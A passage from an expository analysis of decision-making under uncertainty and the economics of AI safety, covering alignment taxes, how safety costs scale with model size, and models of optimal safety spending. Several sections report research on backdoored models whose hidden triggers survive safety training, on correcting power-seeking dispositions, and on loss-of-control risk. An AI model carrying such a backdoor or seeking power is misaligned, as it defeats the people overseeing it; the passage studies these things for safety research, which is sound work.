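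The same applies to discount rates. DeCanio and colleagues left out a rate of zero, which some economists defend, because their optimisation problem has no solution at that rate. If the list of rates had started at 3%, the rule could not have chosen 2%. Manski and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculation assumes one of the six models is right.

A budget holder can reduce this sensitivity by using what is known about the weights, even if it is only a range. Suppose C's weight is between 10% and 30%, and A and B share the rest equally. If the budget holder chooses the reserve that keeps the expected loss close to the lowest possible for every weight in this range, the reserve is about 76. This is between the 51 set by relying fully on the weights and the 99.6 set by ignoring them.

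### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. The analyst tests the plan in many simulated futures, looks for the conditions under which it fails, then revises the plan and tests it again. The method is meant for deep uncertainty. *Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges*, by Wessel, Iyer and colleagues, describes this as a state in which nobody knows, or people cannot agree, how likely different futures are.

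For example, a planner might reserve 60 for a product whose cost is 100 today and follows an experience curve. The table shows the product's future cost for different learning rates and numbers of doublings in cumulative production.

| Learning rate | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 4 doublings | 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 |
| 15% | 85 | 72 | 61 | 52 | 44 |
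| 20% | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |
| 25% | 75 | 56 | 42 | 32 | 24 |

The reserve is too small in ten of the twenty cases. The condition "production doubles no more than twice" describes seven of these failures and only one of the ten successes. Analysts call the search for such short descriptions scenario discovery, and they use software for it when there are thousands of runs and many inputs. The planner can then consider whether production might grow that slowly. If it might, the plan could include a second payment that becomes available if production hasn't doubled within, say, seven years.

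The share of runs in which a plan fails depends on which cases the analyst includes, so it is not a probability. The reserve fails in half of the cases here because of the learning rates and doublings chosen for the table, and adding a row for a rate of 30% would lower that share. The table also has no case in which costs rise, as they do in model C. To find failures caused by model structure, an analyst has to include runs from several models.

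Wessel and colleagues ran one global energy model 5,760 times, covering every combination of the values they chose for eleven uncertain factors. Across a wide range of these futures, larger economies and developing regions faced the most severe economic effects of the move to clean energy. This finding is useful for planning because it doesn't depend on one scenario, but it could still depend on the structure of the model that all the runs share. *Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* reports a similar exercise with climate policies. An uncoordinated carbon tax cost the most in the majority of simulated futures, but cooperation between regions sometimes cost more than independent action.

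### Research budgets and power systems

Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, in *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, looked for public research budgets that make sense under several models and expert forecasts. They considered low, medium and high spending on each of five technologies, which gave 243 portfolios. The technologies were solar power, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. They judged the portfolios using three models of climate damage (DICE, FUND and PAGE) combined with three expert surveys on how research would improve the technologies.

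They discarded a portfolio only if another did better under all nine combinations of survey and damage model. Such a portfolio would also do worse than the other under any weighted average of the nine, so this step needs no weights. With a carbon tax that starts at $125 a ton in 2025 and rises by 3% a year, 16 portfolios remained.

All 16 included high spending on solar power and electricity from biomass, so a government could fund both without first deciding which survey or damage model to believe. The level of spending on nuclear power depended mainly on the damage model. DICE led to high spending under almost any weighting of the expert surveys, while FUND and PAGE led to medium spending. For biofuels and carbon capture, most of the disagreement came from differences between the surveys, which are differences in parameters rather than model structure.

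The method narrows the choice but still leaves several portfolios. These cost from $81 million to $511 million a year, depending mostly on how much they spend on nuclear power or carbon capture. The method left 37 portfolios with a $50 tax and 56 with no tax. Kanyako and colleagues explain that weaker policies allow more warming, so the damage models' results can differ more. The expert surveys date from 2008 to 2013, and all nine combinations used the same model of the energy system, so the agreement on solar power and biomass is less broad than it may seem.

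Duan and Caldeira (2023), in *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems*, examined what happens when planners build for the wrong costs. They took low, middle and high projections of the 2050 costs of solar power, onshore wind, offshore wind, geothermal power and batteries, which makes 243 combinations. For each combination, they designed the cheapest carbon-free US electricity system, then recalculated that system's cost under all 243 combinations.

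Systems with a lower average cost also tended to vary less in cost. Systems that relied on geothermal power were more expensive on average and riskier, because the projected fall in its cost ranged from about 12% to 73%. Geothermal power dominated the cheapest system if it alone became cheap, but wasn't used at all if the other technologies became cheap too. Duan and Caldeira therefore suggest building what is economical now, funding research on a broad range of technologies and revising the plan as costs become clearer.

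Duan and Caldeira's study varies the costs that go into one model and treats all the projections as equally likely, so it deals with parameter uncertainty. But planners could test a system designed under one cost structure in the same way, by recalculating its cost under the others. The study also shows how early spending can limit later choices. When they simulated construction year by year from 2019, the system in 2050 cost more than one designed from scratch, because plants from earlier years were still in use.

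### Waiting and paying to learn

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something instead of before. In the reserve example, a budget holder who knew the exact cost in advance would lose nothing, so under the original weights this knowledge is worth the whole expected loss, 17.3. Learning only whether model C is right is worth 14.2. A study that gives the correct answer about C 80% of the time is worth about 8. A study that could only move C's weight to 18% or 22% is worth nothing, because the best reserve would be 51 either way.

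Information is especially valuable before irreversible spending. Suppose a programme with the same three possible costs brings a benefit of 60. The expected cost is 54.8, so starting now has an expected gain of 5.2. If the government can first learn which model is right, it will go ahead only if the cost is 25 or 51, which raises the expected gain to 17.6. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay and the research together cost less than the difference, 12.4.

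A planner learns more by waiting when the models' predictions diverge sooner. From a starting cost of 100, models A, B and C predict costs of about 70, 85 and 105 after five years. These are easy to tell apart unless prices fluctuate a lot. The two models of the heating bill still give similar predictions after ten years.

Waiting can also prevent learning. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* describes how a mistaken belief can persist indefinitely because policymakers' own choices affect the evidence they see. A government that believes solar panels get cheaper with time alone has no reason to subsidise them. If production then keeps growing at its old rate, prices will fall as the government expected, even if growing production is the real cause. Experiments could correct the belief, but large ones are expensive and small ones may not show what would happen at scale.

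Buying 9 GW of the PEM electrolyser stacks discussed earlier could serve as such an experiment. With a learning rate of 20%, the purchase would lower their price from $600 to about $300 per kilowatt if PEM stacks have their own learning curve, but only to about $540 if they share one with alkaline stacks. It would cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, and would help a government find out whether reaching $300 takes $3 billion or $60 billion before it commits to the larger sum. A price of around $450 would suggest partial spillover between the two technologies, though a change in the price of platinum or iridium could produce the same result.

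## What AI safety costs and how that cost might grow

A forecaster projecting the cost of AI safety has to decide which costs to count and what makes each one grow. Safety work is meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, either through its own errors or by helping someone who intends harm. The safety tax, which many researchers call the alignment tax, is the amount this work adds to the cost of building a system.

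### Kinds of cost

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates three costs:

- Lost performance: the safer system does worse at some task than the same system without the safety work.
- Development effort: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the system's answers.
- Delay: the time developers need to turn a newly trained model into one that is safe enough to release.

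Development effort is the easiest safety cost to express in money. Leike, then at OpenAI, guessed that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of this effort didn't depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model that cost ten times as much would have added only 0.5–2% to its cost, although developers of expensive models can also justify larger safety teams.

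Lost performance can be measured in money as the cost of the extra computing needed to restore it. Some systems answer better if they produce several answers and pick the best one. If a safer system needs two answers to match the performance that a less safe system reaches with one, it uses 100% more computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40% for this case, counting all four answers instead of only the three extra ones. This method doesn't work when extra computing can't restore what was lost, for example if the system refuses a legitimate request. The tax can also be negative. People preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

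Delay costs a developer the profit it would have earned and any computing capacity it has paid for but can't use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a month, so a pause that left a tenth of the capacity idle for a month would cost around $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion. The pause would cost less if the company used that capacity to serve customers. Lost profit is harder to estimate because it depends on whether competitors pause too.

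Delays from safety training may not keep getting shorter. OpenAI took about nine months to do this training for GPT-3, but by 2022 it could do it in three months by reusing data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating this trend, since more capable models will eventually need new techniques.

A full projection also needs categories for evaluation, security and legal compliance. Evaluation can take as much computing as the correction itself. In the experiments on open models in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), evaluation took 45–71% of the processor time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A forecaster who left out evaluation would have to multiply the estimate by 1.8 to 3.4 to include it. That total would still exclude the cost of finding the failures.

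Security can add cost through delay as well as direct spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. Part of the cost of legal compliance probably depends on how many jurisdictions a company operates in, not on the size of its models, so that part needs its own growth assumption.

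### Safety tax functions

Some safety problems have a solution that engineers can keep using at little cost. Builders who know how to make fire-resistant walls can use them in much larger buildings. Other problems continue as the technology develops. In computer security, for example, every new system gives attackers new openings.

A safety tax function covers both cases. Let C be the total spent so far on making a technology more capable, and S the total safety spending needed to keep its risk below a chosen level. The required tax is S/C, and the function describes how that tax changes as C grows. The table gives three invented functions that agree until C reaches 10.

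| Capability spending so far | Constant share | Problem solved once | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (10%) |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 30 (3%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 30 (0.3%) | 228 (2.3%) |

In the second structure, developers solve the problem by the time capability spending reaches 100 and need no further safety spending. In the mixture, safety spending continues at 2% of any later capability spending. The required totals in the last row differ by a factor of 33, but a forecaster with data from only the first two rows could not tell the structures apart.

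The cumulative share also doesn't show how steep the peak is. As capability spending rises from 10 to 100, developers in the second and third structures spend 29 on safety and 90 on capability, so safety spending is 32% of capability spending. If capability jumped suddenly, nearly all new work might have to go into safety for a while. Competing companies would probably find a high or sudden peak harder to pay for than a low share that lasts, because each company gains by spending less than the others.

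There are reasons to expect safety's share of spending to peak and then level off. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine use of known methods. In between, developers also have to pay for the research that finds those methods. But the peak may be small or absent if most of the safety research happens early.

Leike describes two possibilities if AI systems do the safety research. In the first, each new generation needs a fixed amount of safety work. If that work would cost 1% as much as developing the new system, and using a safer but less efficient AI system to do it adds 1,000%, the work still costs only 11% as much as development. In the second, researchers find a solution that works for every later generation. They then need only enough money to reach it in time, so an added cost of 1,000% might be acceptable.

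All these functions assume a fixed level of acceptable risk. Reducing risk below that level costs more, and when nobody knows how hard the problem is, the cost of even a small reduction could be modest or enormous. Projections can't be compared unless each one states the level of risk it assumes.

### The alignment burden and its exponent

Canale proposes a formula that researchers can fit to experiments:

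B = a × N^α

N is the model's capability, which Canale mostly measures by the number of parameters. The alignment burden, B, is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, which consists of a test and a tolerated failure rate. Researchers can measure B as the number of failures they find with a fixed amount of effort, the training needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it. Each risk has its own constant a and exponent α.

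If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share of it spent on safety grows as N^(α−1). This gives three regimes, illustrated here by a model that becomes 100 times as large:

| Regime | Example exponent | Burden | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling helps (α below 1) | 0.6 | 16 times as large | falls to 16% of its old value |
| Keeps pace (α near 1) | 1.0 | 100 times as large | unchanged |
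| Alignment debt (α above 1) | 1.5 | 1,000 times as large | 10 times as large |

The threshold exponent of 1 depends on the budget used for comparison. If developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, N, training compute grows as N². A safety cost that grows as N^1.5 then falls as a share of training compute, even though it rises per parameter.

Adding up several risks makes the total cost harder to extrapolate. Suppose one risk costs 99 today and grows with model size to the power 0.5, while another costs 1 and grows with model size to the power 1.2. When models are 100 times as large, the total has grown from 100 to 1,241. A single power law fitted to these two points predicts about 15,400 after another hundredfold increase, but the true total is about 73,000, most of it from the risk that was initially smaller. Canale proves that a single power law fitted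 to small models always underestimates the total for larger ones if the total is a sum of such power laws with different exponents. It may not underestimate the total if some risks level off or disappear in larger models.

### What the first measurements show

Canale preregistered the studies, publishing the method and decision rule before analysing the results. The first study used existing data on Pythia, a family of open language models, in eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Each model had learned to recognise spam, and an attacker tried to fool it by adding text to the messages. The computing needed to reduce the attacker's success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. As a share of the computing used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3% in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

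The second study used the same training method to correct Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at every size. It tested three risks in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with targets of at most 10% false answers, at most 5% answers showing a risky disposition such as seeking power, and at most 55% agreement with a user's stated view. It also tested a fourth risk, a backdoor, which is a planted response that a secret trigger sets off, in five sizes up to 14 billion parameters.

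A risk counted as "scaling helps" only if its whole interval lay below 0.9. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% ones because they are adjusted for testing several risks at once.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam filters (Pythia) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
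| Agreeing with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not estimable | | Undetermined |

The results for false answers and risky dispositions held in a second model family, Qwen3, across five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions, but the second depends heavily on the smallest model and rises to 0.85 without it.

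Larger untrained models agreed with users 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the smallest, yet the largest usually needed only 128 to 256 training examples to correct this. The frequency of a fault is therefore a poor guide to the cost of fixing it. Training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, so adding up the costs of correcting each fault separately could overstate the total.

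The backdoor with an unknown trigger is the most worrying result. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when it was unknown, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. A cost projection based on faults that developers can already see would miss such cases. However, Canale had locked the backdoor into a part of the model that the safety training couldn't edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

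The favourable exponents are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the advantage came from the smaller models. For risky dispositions, the exponent in a curved fit reaches about 0.99 at 72 billion parameters (interval 0.63 to 1.33). If models then became 100 times as large, the burden would grow 9-fold with an exponent of 0.48 and 96-fold with 0.99. For false answers, the largest model started at 12%, close to the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the result became undetermined.

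The spam study has a similar weakness because its smaller models went through more rounds of training than the larger ones. This probably made the smaller models look more expensive to protect and so lowered the exponent. The Qwen tests used questions with two possible answers, so part of the correction may have been adaptation to that format. Canale does not say which regime applies to today's most capable systems.

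### A fixed part and a part that shrinks

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) uses geometry to derive the tax, which is the performance a model loses through safety training. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents a text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space, and that safety training moves the points along the safety direction. If that direction is at right angles to every capability direction, the training does not reduce performance.

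The tax rate, τ, is the fraction of the safety direction's squared length that lies within the space spanned by the capabilities. If there is only one capability, at 60° to the safety direction, τ is 0.25. Training could still achieve √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the maximum safety gain without affecting that capability.

Some overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Young suggests that persuading and manipulating people may use the same skills, so a model can't lose one without losing some of the other. Other overlap arises because a model has to pack many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. The expected tax rate is approximately

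τ = τ₀ + m′/d

Here τ₀ is the fixed part and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only through crowding. If τ₀ is 0.04 and m′ is 40, the rate falls from 0.08 with 1,000 dimensions to 0.05 with 4,000 and about 0.043 with 16,000. Even with m′ constant, the second part shrinks slowly relative to model size, because the number of parameters in a typical language model grows at least as fast as the square of d. If m′ grows as fast as d, the second part doesn't shrink at all.

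The formula for the second part assumes that models pack unrelated features at random, though real models learn structured arrangements. The theory also covers only average performance and small changes to a model, and Young expects a higher tax for safety against deliberate attacks. Young reports no new measurements, and shows that several earlier experiments fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, because other theories would fit them too.

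A tax rate of 0.05 describes a trade-off between safety and performance, not the share of a budget spent on safety, so a forecaster would still have to convert the lost performance into computing or lost sales. The theory doesn't cover development effort or delay.

### Paying only for high-risk tasks

Companies might avoid much of the cost by using expensive safeguards only where a mistake could be catastrophic. A safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the total cost if it applies to 0.1% of tasks, and roughly doubles the total if it applies to 1%. Developers could use such a safeguard for changes to their most advanced models, for example, and leave routine office work to cheaper systems. They could also design their processes so that risky steps happen in few places, just as companies let only a few employees move money out of the company's bank account.

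This argument partly answers the objection that competition makes expensive safety impossible. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might drive away customers who can easily switch. The saving also depends on identifying dangerous tasks accurately. If a filter catches all of the 0.1% of tasks that are dangerous but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the extra cost rises from 10% to about 208%. A filter that misses dangerous tasks would be cheaper but less safe. The share of high-risk tasks may also grow as AI systems take on more important work.

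### What developers spend now

Publications are one rough measure of current effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI research posts, 86 Anthropic research posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

Readers pointed out that the search had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic website, which could account for some of the fall. They also noted that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Safety's share of publications can therefore be much larger than its share of projects. If a company devotes 10% of its projects to safety, and publishes 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, safety makes up 47% of its publications. A short post also counts as much as a project that took years.

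Staff numbers are closer to actual spending. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be about 350 people on a large airliner. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, they would be about 7% of the roughly 5,300 employees that Mowshowitz reports for September 2026. But many engineers work on both safety and capability, and a headcount leaves out computing, which is often the larger expense.

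In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to figures the Indian Express took from the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public. Every 1% of that spending devoted to safety would cost about $90 million in six months. The total doesn't show what percentage went to safety, and accountants would have to decide how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more useful. The prospectus is also written for investors, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

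Better figures would still show only what companies choose to spend, while a safety tax function describes what they would need to spend to reach a given level of risk. How much they should spend depends on both the cost and the harm avoided.

### Observations that would separate the structures

The most useful evidence would be the cost of reaching the same safety target in successive generations of models. If that cost stayed a stable share of development spending, it would support a constant tax. If the share rose and then fell, it would suggest that developers had solved a major problem. Companies would have to keep the test and the tolerated failure rate unchanged, or retest old models whenever they changed either. Otherwise, cost increases caused by stricter standards would look like evidence that the problem had become harder.

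For the alignment burden, the exponent between the largest models matters more than the average over all sizes, but it is hard to measure precisely. With five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, estimating the exponent to within 0.1 requires knowing the burden at each size to within about 11%. In the spam study, points typically deviated from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

Young proposes plotting the performance lost on each task against the number of dimensions. If the loss keeps falling, crowding is the likely cause and larger models will help. If it levels off above zero, that part of the loss is probably permanent. To test whether expensive safeguards can stay confined to a few tasks, a company could record how many tasks its filter flags and have people check samples of flagged and unflagged tasks.

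Hidden faults need a different test, because a low measured cost may only mean that the evaluators missed the expensive problems. Researchers can plant faults in models of several sizes and check what fraction a separate team finds. If that fraction falls as models grow, the measured exponent is too low. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a good result leaves some doubt.

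A peak is hardest to recognise in advance, because the cost rises both when a problem will soon be solved and when it will keep getting worse. An early hint is whether old methods still work on new models. If developers can reuse them with little change for several generations, the cost is more likely to level off, but if each generation needs new research, the peak is probably still ahead.

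## Models of how much to spend on AI safety

The future cost of AI safety, developers' current spending on it and the amount worth spending are three different amounts. Suppose keeping a risk below 1% would cost $50 billion, developers now spend $2 billion, and avoiding the harm is worth $30 billion. The forecast cost is $50 billion, even though the full programme isn't worth buying. A smaller programme might still be worth buying.

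The economic models below estimate what it would be worth spending, so nobody should use their results as forecasts of what safety will cost.

### Giving up consumption to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

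In the model, society divides its income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of T years, humanity either goes extinct or survives. Society chooses x to

maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts that value to the present. Safety spending lowers consumption now and raises the chance of living on. The risk function is

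δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of it. The effectiveness of spending, α, equals −T × ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
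| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Length of the period in years (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Risk aversion (θ) | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left after ten years, so the value falls to 135, or about 122 after discounting. With income set to 1, the best level of spending then solves

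e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)²

The solution is 0.158, so society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk.

Society should spend nothing on AI safety if the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's model, this is approximately the case when ξ × T × W < 1, where W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

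### Ten million simulations

Jones then drew the first five parameters at random from the ranges in the table, treating every value in a range as equally likely. Over 10 million runs, the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best level was zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and positive but below 1% in the remaining 1.8%.

The average is only about half the baseline result, mainly because low draws reduce spending more than high draws raise it. Raising the extinction risk from 1% to 1.5% increases optimal spending by about 4 percentage points, to 20.2%, while reducing the risk to 0.5% lowers it by 7.5 points, to 8.3%. This is Jensen's inequality again, here for a curve that bends downwards. The simulated periods are also longer, averaging 12.5 years, which spreads the effort over more years and lowers the yearly amount.

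These figures come from the January 2025 draft, which calls spending at least 1% of GDP a year "optimal" in most scenarios. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps this main conclusion but words it more cautiously, saying that such spending "can be justified". In an article by Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he works, Jones says he can't give an exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

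### Counting all ten years

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high even on the draft's own assumptions. Over ten years it adds up to 1.6 years' GDP, but eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years' GDP. Each person would give up about $88,000 of consumption for a reduction in risk worth about $23,000.

The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units. The equation measures the value of life in single years but counts the ten-year loss of consumption only once. Counting the loss in all ten years changes 4.23 to 0.423 and reduces optimal spending at the baseline to zero. Optimal spending is positive only when the extinction risk exceeds about 2.4%.

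According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on computer security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit applies to Jones's risk function once every year's cost is counted. If the loss that spending could remove is worth 0.6 years of GDP, the limit is about 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the spending is.

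With a higher risk, the corrected equation again gives large figures. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If all of that risk fell within the next ten years, the equation would give 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore depends on a risk well above the draft's baseline of 1%.

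### One structure in every run

All 10 million runs use the same risk function, in which each additional dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. The simulations therefore cover only parameter uncertainty, and the 65.1% is a share of parameter combinations within this one structure.

Safety research might instead need a minimum scale. For example, a method of controlling AI systems may be worthless until it covers every dangerous system. Suppose spending has no effect until it reaches a threshold, after which the removable risk falls as in Jones's function. The table shows the best spending with the baseline parameters and the draft's way of counting years. The same figures apply to a risk of 10% if every year counts.

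| Threshold, share of GDP a year | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| 5% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 13% | 25.4% |
| 14% | 0 |

If society has to spend a threshold amount on AI safety before it gets any benefit, the best amount to spend at first rises with the threshold. Once the threshold exceeds about 13.6% of GDP, the cost of reaching it outweighs the benefit, and the best amount drops from about 26% of GDP to zero. If the threshold is 10%, a government that spent the simulations' average of 8.1% would get no benefit.

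The rule for spending nothing also fails here because it depends only on the effect of the first dollar. Below a threshold that effect is always zero, so the rule gives an answer of zero even when 23.2% is best. The 37% limit can fail too, because if a risk disappears completely once spending reaches a fixed sum, that sum is worth paying even if it is almost as large as the expected loss.

### Who should give up computing power

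In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company that wants to do more safety research should take the computing power from customers or from capability research. In the baseline, capability research uses 50% of a company's computing power, customers 45% and safety research 5%. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

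A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the total risk of humans losing control of AI. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking computing power from customers doesn't change the pace of development, but taking it from capability research slows it. This gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each dangerous level, but also postpones the end of the period. Once the period ends, the company no longer needs capability research and can give its computing power to customers, so the cost of delay depends on how much of that power customers could use.

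Gan finds that the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers' share if they would get more than 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff period. If they would get less, some should come from capability research too. Customers would get 95% if they could use all the freed capacity, and 45% if they could use none of it.

The answer changes with the calibration. In the table, "always" means whether or not customers can use the freed capacity.

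| Assumption changed | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% | Depends on the freed capacity |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97.4% | Always research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Always customers |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power | 116.0% | Always research |
| Extra customer services lose value faster | 239.9% | Always research |
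| Extra customer services lose value more slowly | 42.9% | Always customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Always research |

Anthropic's accounts suggest that capability research should contribute to safety spending. In the model, capability research is always the cheaper source once its starting share exceeds 64%, and at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64%. In 2025, the share that went to uses other than paying customers was 62% at Anthropic and, by one estimate, about half at OpenAI.

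Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% at customers' expense lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51%. The starting probability of 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut this probability to 40%. The results depend on these judgements, so they are not evidence that safety research works this well. The funding threshold is less sensitive to them and stays at 63.5% if the starting probability is 25%.

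Unlike Jones, Gan also varies the structure, using 13 versions of how safety research might work. For each budget, the regulator commits to fixed shares chosen by minimax regret. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't speed up capability, the result is within 0.28 percentage points of that from the best fixed shares tested for that version. When safety work does speed up capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even with the smallest budget and full use of the freed capacity. Risk can be high even when regret is small. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen shares leave a 99% probability of catastrophe, and knowing in advance that the danger would continue would barely have helped.

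### Paying to remove the risk entirely

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals match human welfare, the economy might grow by 30% a year. If they don't, humanity dies out, immediately or later. They ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth, and how much people should pay to avoid it.

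The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which the risk-aversion parameter θ measures. With θ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28% (misprinted in one passage as 0.0028%). Lowering θ to 1 raises it to 45%. When θ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, so no amount of growth can make up for a substantial risk of death.

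The acceptable risk also depends on the consumption level at which life stops being worth living, which Growiec and Prettner set at the minimum for survival. Their results are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. If consumption is in dollars, the minimum is about $1 a year. Raising it to $1,000 in the same formula would increase the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 9%.

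For the second question, Growiec and Prettner use θ = 1, which they consider cautious. At that value, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With growth of 30% a year, they would be back at today's consumption after about seven years, so this is less extreme than it sounds. With a survival minimum of $1,000, the figure would be about 75%. To avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk after fifty years, they should be willing to give up about 25%.

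Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their percentages are the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, and their model has no equation for how spending lowers the risk. If money can't buy complete safety, the best amount to spend may be much lower, as in Jones's runs with ineffective spending.

Current spending is tiny by comparison. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, and all computing not used to serve paying customers was for research, the company spent about $390 million on computing for safety in six months. One percent of American GDP in 2023 was about $270 billion. Because the gap is so large, the exact percentage matters less than whether more money would lower the risk.

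### Objections to valuing extinction this way

Economists estimate the value of a life from small risks to individuals, such as those of a dangerous job. Most people couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, so a value of that size can't be applied to large risks without adjustment. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because in it each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

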